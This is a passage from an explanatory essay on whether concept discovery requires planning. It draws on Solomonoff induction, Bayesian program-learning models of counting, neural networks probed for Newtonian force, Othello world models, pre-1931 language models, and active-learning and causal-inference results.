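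This is a more promising model of discovery than the zebra example, since "attracted by magnets but not a magnet" isn't a visible feature of a paper clip. But the learner is no longer just eliminating hypotheses, and is much closer to searching by trial and selection. It also starts with a grammar that limits which theories it can form. According to Deigan, Ullman and his co-authors concede that Fodor was right in one sense, because everything the learner needs to represent its final theory is available from the start.

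### A list of every program

If a fixed list fails because it leaves out hypotheses, one solution is to include every hypothesis a computer can calculate. Solomonoff induction, which Benson-Tilsen used as an example of understanding that nobody is in a position to use, does this. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the hypotheses are all the programs that could output such a string. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data. It then gives each possible next bit a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output that bit.

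Solomonoff proved that this method needs surprisingly little data. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the limit on the expected total of these squared errors, over a string of any length, as −½ ln P(μ), where P(μ) is the starting weight of the true source. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) therefore implies, for a true program of length L with weight 2^−L:

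expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × L

If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347. The average squared error over the first million bits is then at most 0.00035.

The reason is easiest to see when the true program involves no chance. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, and the true program has a weight of 2^−1000. Whenever the weighted majority predicts the wrong bit, the programs that predicted it drop out, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. After 1,000 wrong predictions, the remaining weight is at most 2^−1000 and all of it belongs to the true program, so there can't be another wrong prediction.

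The predictor does this without choosing any of its data. So in principle, a learner that passively rules out hypotheses needs very little evidence to learn even a complicated rule.

The method is impractical to compute. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need roughly 3 × 10^284 years to try them all. Even that search only roughly approximates the real method, which no computer can carry out exactly, as *The New AI* notes. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are merely slow.

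### In the list but out of reach

Every concept that a computer could represent is somewhere in Solomonoff's list. Rule and Piantadosi turn this against Fodor. They think human minds, like general-purpose programming languages, can in principle express any computation. If so, there is nothing left for a new concept to add to what the mind could express, and learning one must consist of something else. In their view, it consists of getting the information that picks the concept out from all the others. They measure how far a learner possesses a concept c by

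T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the number of bits needed to specify the concept and R(c) is the number that the learner still has to get from outside.

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with three word processors that can display exactly the same texts. The text of *The Hobbit* takes about 587,000 bits to specify. An ordinary word processor can display it only if somebody types in practically all of those bits, so the program possesses almost none of the book. The second word processor also has nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user has to supply only the order of the chapters, and since there are 19! possible orders, that takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. The third has a button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences, so the user has to supply about 52,400 bits, and the program possesses 91% of the book. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%,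 but they used the natural logarithm for that calculation.)

This explains well how a concept can be expressible and yet not available, but it leaves out computing time. A learner may have received enough data to single out one program of 1,000 bits and still have 2^1000 programs to search through. By the formula, it possesses the concept completely because it has all the information it needs, even though in practice it has nothing it can use.

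A Solomonoff predictor with unlimited computing power would have much of what it means to have a concept, because it would reuse what it had learned. Suppose two problems in different fields each take 1,000 bits to specify, and 600 of those bits are a definition that they share. Together they take about 1,400 bits, so the limit on total error for both is about 485, compared with 693 if they had nothing in common. After meeting the definition in one field, the predictor would need less evidence in the next. But nobody could extract the concept and explain it to a student, because the predictor works by combining the predictions of many programs, and none of them need contain a part that anyone would recognise as, for example, "mass".

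Only learners with limited computing power have to find a concept on the list before they can use it. For them, finding one concept can also change which others they can reach. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't think a thought that needs six. But if it first forms two groups of three and names each group, it can combine the two names, which adds the six-symbol thought to its list.

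Intermediate steps help an eliminator as much as they would help the nanobot designer. With fifty steps of 20 bits each, it has about 52 million possibilities to try instead of 2^1000. But this works only if every step improves its predictions of the data. If the first forty-nine don't, the eliminator has no reason to prefer them to anything else of the same length.

### Counting as a program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, applied this way of thinking to Carey's example. Their model uses Bayes' rule to choose among small programs, each of which takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The building blocks include tests for whether a set has one, two or three members, operations such as removing an object from a set, and a way of moving to the next word in the counting list. A program may also be recursive, meaning that it calls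 itself. Before it is given any data, the model assigns higher probability to short programs and lower probability to recursive ones.

The data are sets of objects paired with number words. Each word appears about as often as it does in recordings of adults talking to children, so small numbers are the most common. Some of the pairings are wrong. The model has no influence over which examples it gets.

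With little data, the best program knows only "one". As more examples arrive, programs that also know "two" and then "three" take over, in the same order as in children. Then the model jumps to a program of a different kind:

- If the set has one object, say "one".
- Otherwise, remove an object, find the word for what is left, and say the next word.

Given four objects, this program removes three of them, one at a time, and reaches "one". It then steps back up through "two" and "three" to "four". It works just as well for nine objects as for four.

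A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the change is sudden. Suppose the model initially treats the counting program as a thousand times less likely than a program that handles only "one", "two" and "three". Both programs give the same answers for small sets, so examples of two shoes or three cats don't affect the comparison. For a set of six, the counting program gives the right word, while the simpler program picks at random from, say, ten words. Each such example therefore favours counting by ten to one, and three of them cancel the initial disadvantage. Adults rarely label large sets for small children, so it may take a long time for a child to hear three such examples.

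People who knew how counting works chose the model's building blocks, including "remove one", "next word" and recursion, so the objection that counting was already latent in them has some merit. But the same parts can also be assembled into many other systems, such as one in which the words start again from "one" after every fifth object. Piantadosi and colleagues found that their model would learn a system of that kind if given data from it. So the data determined which concept the model learned, and before receiving the data, it couldn't give the number of objects in a set of seven.

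In the model, then, passive elimination produces a usable concept that the learner didn't have, and it needs only modest resources. How new the concept is depends on whether children start with parts similar to the model's. If they do, counting is closer to "prime number" than to a learner's first concept of a fraction, because children could define it in two lines using the vocabulary they already have. If Carey is right that children have no way to state it beforehand, the model leaves out the most interesting step, which is how they become able to express it.

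### When the truth isn't on the list

No real learner can search Solomonoff's list, and any list short enough to search leaves out some hypotheses. A cautious learner can at least allow for this by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else".

In the number-triples game, suppose a learner gives "equal steps" a probability of 0.9 and "something else" 0.1, and allows a 1% chance that any announcement is false. When it hears that 1-4-9 fits, it can update only if it knows how likely that announcement would be if "something else" were true. If that likelihood is 50%, the probability of "something else" rises to 85%. If it is 5%, the probability rises only to 36%. But "something else" isn't a rule, so the learner can't work out this likelihood from the game.

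Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, developed a version of Bayesian reasoning for this situation, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a set of possible probability assignments, so the learner doesn't have to choose a single figure. They also add a rule for what to do when somebody thinks of a new theory. Its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the old theories keep their proportions. If two theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1, a new theory might receive 0.04. That leaves 0.06 for theories nobody has thought of yet, and the two old theories are still at two to one. But the rule applies only after somebody has thought of the new theory, and it doesn't explain how they do so.

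A learner that accepts new theories also becomes easier to mislead. A Bayesian learner's predictions are normally guaranteed to converge to the truth if the true hypothesis is on its list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee. The danger is that someone can keep proposing theories made to fit the past. After fifty triples, for example, someone can always propose a rule that allows exactly the triples that have fitted so far. That rule fits all the past data but will probably fail on the next triple, and then someone can propose another.

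The paper's remedy is to give a new theory no credit for data that predate it. This restores a version of the guarantee, but it also excludes some evidence that scientists have found persuasive. General relativity, for example, won support partly by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

Scientists also work from incomplete lists. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In a review of the book, Votsis summarises Stanford's claim that scientists throughout history have failed to think of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Stanford's main case study is biological inheritance. He concludes that people should be less confident in today's fundamental theories, since eliminating every known rival to a theory proves little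 if scientists never thought of the true one.

Those scientists could plan, but they failed to think of the alternatives, sometimes for generations. So being able to plan doesn't guarantee a complete list of hypotheses. Somebody did eventually think of the missing theories, though, and a learner that only eliminated hypotheses from its original list would never have done that.

### What elimination leaves open

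The counting model neither plans nor chooses its data, so it is a counterexample to the claim that discovery without a planner is logically impossible. Fodor could reply that the model was able to express counting all along, but that objection would also disqualify every human discoverer whose mind could already express the idea.

Elimination alone can't refute the more serious claim, that no method without planning can discover concepts with a practical amount of computation. For a hard concept with no rewarding intermediate steps, searching every program is impractical, and shortening the list lets whoever shortens it decide what the learner can find. Some other process has to supply new hypotheses, but that process may not need to plan. Carey's children notice an analogy, the child at the zoo looks at a zebra, and the magnet model changes its theory at random. None of these involves planning,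 though nobody has yet shown that any of them scales up to a concept like mass.

This work also does not rule out the weakest claim, that planning only makes discovery faster, because none of it compares a system that eliminates hypotheses with one that plans on the same problem.

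## Do systems trained only to predict form new concepts?

A neural network can learn without anyone writing out its hypotheses in advance. It starts with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them slightly after each batch of examples to reduce its prediction errors. The network develops internal quantities that its developers never specified. If it is trained only to predict data that people collected, it forms these quantities without planning or choosing what to observe. Whether any of them are concepts depends on whether the network can apply them to new cases.

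### Kepler without Newton

Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a concept of force that also applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits also learns Newton's concept of force.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. It had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens, or units of data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets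 stood still.

Accurate predictions don't reveal which concepts produced them, so Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive-bias probe":

1. Choose the concepts to look for. Here they were the relative positions, relative velocities and masses that determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. Together these make up the system's "state".
2. Invent a small prediction task in which the right answer depends only on the state. The researchers made 100 such tasks, each with 100 examples.
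3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each task.
4. Ask all the copies for answers on the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers, and whether inputs with different states get different ones. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

A hundred examples leave many possible answers for the new inputs, so each copy has to extrapolate, and its extrapolations show which similarities it relies on. The planetary network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

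It also did badly when the researchers trained it to output forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its answers. Five samples of its answers produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The oracle's answers produced Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², all five times.

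The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses. The network received only positions, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing two forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements carry information about both masses, and the formula was still wrong. So the missing masses probably don't explain the failure.

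Three language models that had presumably read about Newton's law many times did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other times were poor. These models are now well out of date, but the result shows that a system can fail to apply a concept that appears in its training text when the prompt doesn't name it.

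### Getting a network to represent force

Part of the problem was how the network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the codes didn't show that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. This makes an inverse-square law hard to learn, because the law depends on distance.

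Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then looked for a representation of force inside the network with a linear probe, which searches for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a chosen quantity.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for force |
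| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the network represented Kepler's ellipses. When it could look back at only two positions, it represented Newton's force. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's current motion. A network given only two positions therefore mainly has to compute the acceleration, which in these simulations is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues never gave the network any information about gravity, but limiting it to two positions left it little else to learn.

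The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on planetary orbits would have picked the network that represents Kepler's ellipses over the one that represents Newton's force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that represents force would do better in unfamiliar situations. If so, the problem may be training on orbits alone, which doesn't favor a concept that also explains other motion, such as a cannonball's.

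In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and tried other changes. Training the network to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared forecasting error from 1.08 to 0.14, although results without this help varied widely between runs. A component that compares the positions and movements of pairs of bodies did better still, with an error of 0.06. But in both cases the developers supplied some of the physics.

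A different version adapted best to forces. It used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own internal state would change as a planet moved. This extra training used no information about forces or masses. Christou and colleagues then gave each network 25 true forces per orbit and measured how well it predicted the directions of the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for this version. A constant error of about 57 degrees would also give a score of 0.54. The result comes from a single pretraining run and at best shows that the network had learned part of the concept.

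*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that predicting the next internal state also helps on language and reasoning tests, and on tests that require looking ahead. So changing what a system predicts can make it better at planning, even though it is still trained to predict. The evidence from video is mixed as well. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) concludes that models trained to predict pixels reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

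### Othello boards and the view from the Sun

Networks trained on the board game Othello provide better evidence that prediction can build concepts. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E6", a square on the eight-by-eight board. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), 99.99% of its moves were legal. The researchers then retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal when they tested it on the full range, which it could hardly have achieved by memorising games.

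According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Li's team found that the network contained a representation of which pieces were on which squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

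Vafa and colleagues question how much this shows. When they trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the results often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. In their probe, the networks also tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that the networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict moves.

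But another experiment in their paper showed that predicting moves had taught a network something it could reuse, even if it wasn't a complete concept of the board. They trained transformers to answer new questions about the board, such as whether black had more pieces than white. A transformer with no earlier training answered this correctly 75% of the time, while one that had first learned to predict moves did so 96% of the time. On whether black had more pieces in the top half than in the bottom half, the scores were 86% and 97%.

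An older network, SciNet, produced a cleaner example. In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020), Iten, Metger and colleagues gave it the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict how they would change. Mars sometimes seems to go backwards when seen from Earth, because Earth overtakes it, but seen from the Sun both planets always move in the same direction. SciNet had to describe the starting situation with a few numbers and update them in a very simple way at each step. The numbers it learned were mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Those angles were never in its data. Its prediction error was below 0.4%, according to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019).

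The developers had required the hidden numbers to change at a steady rate, but *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned the rule of change as well. It also found mixtures of the two angles, and it learned that they change at a constant speed without having that requirement built in.

SciNet's angles belong to the middle grade of newness, since they make the planets' movements much simpler to describe. Copernicus went further and concluded that Earth is a planet. SciNet is still a better example of discovery by prediction than the two-position network, whose restriction nearly determined the answer, because SciNet's preference for few numbers that change simply is general and includes nothing about the Sun. In both cases, people who already knew the concept had to recognise it inside the network. Liu and colleagues point out that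 a linear probe works only if someone knows what to look for.

### Can a model from 1900 discover relativity?

A model that learns from text has far more ideas to work with than one trained on planets or board games, but it may only be recalling a historical discovery that it has read about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this by leaving the names of the ideas out of the question. An open-weight model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted existing theory, as Einstein's reinterpreted Lorentz's. It was right 87% of the time with the names and 48% without them, while guessing would get 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed.

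A stricter test is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a cutoff of 1911, to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"), reports on early attempts, including one by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it didn't develop the idea.

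Hla also went beyond prediction by using reinforcement learning to train a version to reason about results that contradict nineteenth-century physics, according to the model page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Somebody who knew where physics was heading had chosen those results, so even a success would have been weak evidence that prediction is enough. The failures don't show that prediction can't work either, because the models are small. *GPT-1905*, a related model, has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy uses Einstein's example to argue more generally that language models lack a way to make such leaps.

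A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford asked it and similar models to write programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. After seeing a few examples, the models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests the model could apply the idea of an inverse in an unfamiliar setting, though the idea was already old.

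Later knowledge also leaks into these models. When asked about 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some of his New Deal laws. Zhang reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Some old documents have the wrong dates, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages can insert present-day facts. Talkie picked up later facts even though its developers avoided those systems.

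*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with questions about 2,344 historical events from before and after the cutoff. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. A wrong answer is evidence against a leak only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, since a model that knows very little will also get later events wrong. In a test of discovery, even one leaked paragraph about relativity could spoil the result.

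Modern models can at least be tested on results published after their training ended. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) checks whether models can produce those exact results. But a correct result stated in familiar terms is a new fact and needn't involve a new concept.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Most text about science comes from people who planned, so a model that learns to predict it may also learn to plan. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first changed some variables to see what they affected, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents did no experiments of their own during training.

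When the systems trained on recordings were allowed to act at test time, they ran experiments, discovered causal links that had never appeared in the recordings, and used those links to reach their goals. In more complicated settings, written explanations helped them generalise. Language models trained only to predict text could also pick up this kind of strategy from a few examples and explanations in a prompt.

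Data that a learner didn't choose may not be enough for it to work out what causes what in a new system, but they can teach it how to find out. So a system trained only to predict may still choose experiments or plan when someone uses it. If talkie's successors rediscover relativity, researchers will have to check whether those systems did it by imitating the way physicists plan. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies than agents that only watch.

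### Agents need world models, but do world models need agents?

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about the connection between acting and predicting. It covers agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for each goal it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

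where δ is a small allowance for error. The theorem says that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, an agent must bet on whether the door will open "at most k times" or "more than k times". If k is six, a good agent bets on "more", which has a 65% chance of being right. If k is seven, it bets on "at most", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from where it switches that the lever works about seven times in ten, so the agent's choices must contain that information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

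The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent has a world model, but a system without goals might have one too, so the theorem doesn't establish that understanding requires agency. SciNet, for example, only predicts, yet it has a model of two planets.

The theorem's "world model" is also only a set of probabilities of what will happen after each action. A system can have very accurate probabilities without a concept that explains them. For example, Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but had no usable concept of force.

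## Does a discoverer have to choose its own observations?

Solomonoff's predictor, the counting model and the planetary networks all learned from data that somebody else had picked. Scientists mostly pick their own, which could matter in two ways. Good choices may make a concept much easier to learn, and some facts may not show up in the data at all until someone intervenes. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues for a strong version of the second claim, that passively observing static data can't teach anyone what happens when a system is disturbed. He says learning this requires interacting with the world, or with a reliable causal model of it.

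Even if both points are right, choosing observations isn't the same as planning, since a one-step query chooser does the first without the second.

### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Suppose an engineer wants to find the melting point of a new alloy, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether it melts. If someone else picks the temperatures at random, she needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the melting point to within a degree, because few of them will happen to fall close to it. If she picks them herself, she can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. She then needs only ten tests, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

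Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that finding a threshold on a line with an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε random examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. For an error rate of one in a million, the learner needs about a million random examples or about 20 chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(m) + 1 chosen examples can match whatever a passive method achieves with m random ones.

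None of this requires planning. If every melting point is equally likely, the most informative next test is always at the middle of the remaining range, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would run the same tests.

Savings this large are unusual, though. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), they typically occur only for fairly simple kinds of rule and when errors in the data are well behaved. Dasgupta describes a case where choosing hardly helps. Suppose the alloy has a useful property only within a band one degree wide. Each test that misses the band rules out about one possible position, so the engineer needs around 500 tests for an even chance of finding it, however cleverly she picks them.

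A different kind of question can sometimes make the search much faster. Suppose a narrow radio dish must point almost exactly at a source to detect it, so only one direction in a thousand works. A second, cruder detector shows only whether the source is in the half-circle in front of it. Ten readings from the crude detector narrow the direction to about a third of a degree, which is enough for the dish to find the source. In Dasgupta's mathematical version, the crude detector's readings correspond to questions about cases so rare that classifying them correctly barely affects the learner's score. These questions are useful only because the answers give information about other cases.

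A one-step chooser can do this if it scores questions the right way, even though it looks like setting a subgoal. It uses the crude detector first if it scores questions by how much information they provide, but ignores it if it scores them by how much they immediately improve its accuracy.

### Working out a machine's hidden states

The engineer already had the concept of a melting point, but asking questions can also help a learner form a concept that doesn't appear in its data.

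A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. It moves between states as it reads a string of symbols, and it accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Suppose an automaton accepts a string of a's and b's whenever the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A learner sees only which strings the automaton accepts. To predict whether it will accept a long string, the learner needs something equivalent to the concept of that remainder.

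The computer scientist Dana Angluin invented an algorithm, L*, that learns such machines. It can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete automaton, and a teacher then either confirms the proposal or supplies a string on which it fails. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through this example:

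1. L* proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything. The teacher answers with bbb, which the real automaton accepts.
2. L* searches for the point where its proposal went wrong. Adding bb to an empty string gives a string that the real automaton rejects, but adding bb to b gives one that it accepts. So "no b's" and "one b" must be different states.
3. The new proposal, with two states, also rejects bbb. Adding a single b separates "two b's" from "no b's", which gives a third state. The string bbb behaves differently from all three, so L* adds a fourth.
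4. The automaton with four states is correct.

For an automaton with m states and an alphabet of k symbols, L* makes at most m proposals and m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n queries about individual strings, where n is the length of the longest string the teacher supplies. With 100 states, two symbols and strings from the teacher of up to 1,024 symbols, L* makes at most 100 proposals and 31,000 queries.

The teacher doesn't have to know the answer. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that the learner can instead test each proposal on random examples and treat any mismatch as the teacher's reply. A proposal that is wrong on 1% of strings has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 such tests.

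L* chooses each query by fixed rules, without estimating how that query will affect the search several steps later. Angluin did the strategic thinking when she wrote the rules.

Without questions, the same task may be impossible to do efficiently. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, prove that an efficient way of learning automata from random examples alone would break the RSA encryption system, even if its predictions were only slightly better than chance. Anyone with a public encryption key can produce unlimited examples of coded messages paired with the originals. If those examples were enough to learn decoding, the encryption would be insecure. Kearns and Valiant construct decoding tasks that small logical formulas can perform, and an earlier result extends the difficulty from formulas to automata.

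The passive learner here lacks computing time. There are at most about 2^1,430 automata with 100 states and two symbols. Each one that is wrong on at least 1% of strings has at most a 0.99 probability of surviving a random example, so after 100,000 examples, any such automaton is very unlikely to remain. The data would therefore be enough for a passive learner with unlimited computing power, which could discard every automaton that contradicts an example. If RSA is secure, no practical passive learner can use this data in general, while L* needs only 31,000 questions. This is the clearest mathematical case in which asking questions makes an impractical discovery practical.

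But questions don't always help. A learner may have to try 2^20 − 1 settings, about a million, to find the one that opens a lock with 20 on-off switches. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov prove that under similar cryptographic assumptions, general logical formulas and several richer kinds of automaton are impractical to learn even with questions. Their proof relies on encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can have any message decoded except the one she wants to read.

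### Which variable is the cause?

In all these examples, choosing saves data or computing time. With cause and effect, no amount of passively collected data may be enough.

Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more are happier. Measure both on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. Two explanations fit:

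- happiness = 0.8 × exercise + other influences
- exercise = 0.8 × happiness + other influences

If the other influences follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.36, both explanations give every survey response the same probability, so applying Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds. A passive learner could predict the next survey as well as possible and still not know whether exercise makes people happy.

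If we pick people at random and have them exercise two standard deviations more than average, the first explanation predicts that their happiness will average 1.6. The second predicts 0, because making people exercise doesn't change what caused their happiness. A fairly small experiment can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which a survey of everyone on Earth couldn't do.

This example depends on the bell curves. Suppose instead that the cause is a coin flip, scored 0 or 1, and the effect is the cause plus a second coin flip. Subtracting the cause from the effect leaves 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the cause was. Now suppose we get the direction backwards and treat the sum as the cause of the first flip. If the sum is 0 or 2, the first flip is certain, but if the sum is 1, the first flip could be either. The leftover uncertainty depends on the supposed cause, which shows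 that the direction is wrong. A method called LiNGAM (for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model") uses this difference to find causes in passive data. It has to assume straight-line relationships, no feedback loops and no hidden common cause.

Passive data may also include interventions that somebody else made. In 1969, for example, the United States began drafting young men in an order set by randomly drawn birthdays. Economists could later compare the earnings of men with different draft numbers, although none of them had run the lottery.

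Bayes' rule gives the same answer no matter who chose the experiment, as long as the learner knows what was done and why. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) lists two conditions for learning about interventions from records. Whoever chose the actions must have used only information that is in the record, and the actions must cover enough of the possibilities. A doctor who gives a drug to patients who look sick, without recording how they looked, breaks the first condition.

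Duraisamy's claim is too strong for an individual learner. Something usually has to disturb the system being studied, but the learner doesn't have to do it. A learner without goals could read every published experiment, and it might even learn how to experiment, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their imitation-trained agents. This helps less with a concept that nobody has had before, because the decisive experiment may be one that nobody has run.

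### Picking the most informative experiment

A system that does choose experiments needs a way to compare them. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956, which researchers now call expected information gain:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, d)]

Here θ is what the experimenter wants to know, d is the experiment and y is its result. H measures uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the possible results. The formula gives how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ.

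If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty about which is true is 1 bit. Test A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. After either result, one theory has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so test A reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. Test B gives a positive result half the time under both theories. Its result is just as hard to predict as test A's, but it doesn't help tell which theory is true.

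Murphy's Model Discovery Agent (MDA) is a research system built around this kind of one-step choice. It keeps a list of possible models, weights them by Bayes' rule and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It uses a language model only to propose new models when even the best one on the list fits badly.

In one set of tests, the task is to find the law that relates the speed of a chemical reaction to seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. MDA starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. In one run, poor fits triggered requests for new laws at steps 6 and 15, and the second request produced a law that sharply reduced the error. On average, MDA needed fewer measurements than the systems that Murphy compared it with. One of those was a language model that made predictions directly from the measurements MDA had chosen, so MDA's advantage didn't come only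 from choosing good data. MDA sometimes did worse than its rivals. In one published example, it had an error of 0.115 after 15 measurements, while a rival system had an error of 0.018.

In another test, MDA modelled the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. It added hidden quantities that its starting models lacked, including one that tracks earlier insulin doses. MDA therefore did more than eliminate candidate models, even though it never looks more than one step ahead when choosing experiments. But the language model had probably read about such quantities, and it may have done some internal planning while writing its proposals. Murphy also wrote the menu of 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses that MDA could choose from.

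### When does looking one step ahead fail?

Always choosing the best next test is often nearly as good as planning. In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), Golovin and Krause proved that the expected score from this approach is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score from the best possible plan with the same number of tests. This holds when tests never lower the score and have diminishing returns, meaning that a test is never expected to add more after other results are in than it would have added before.

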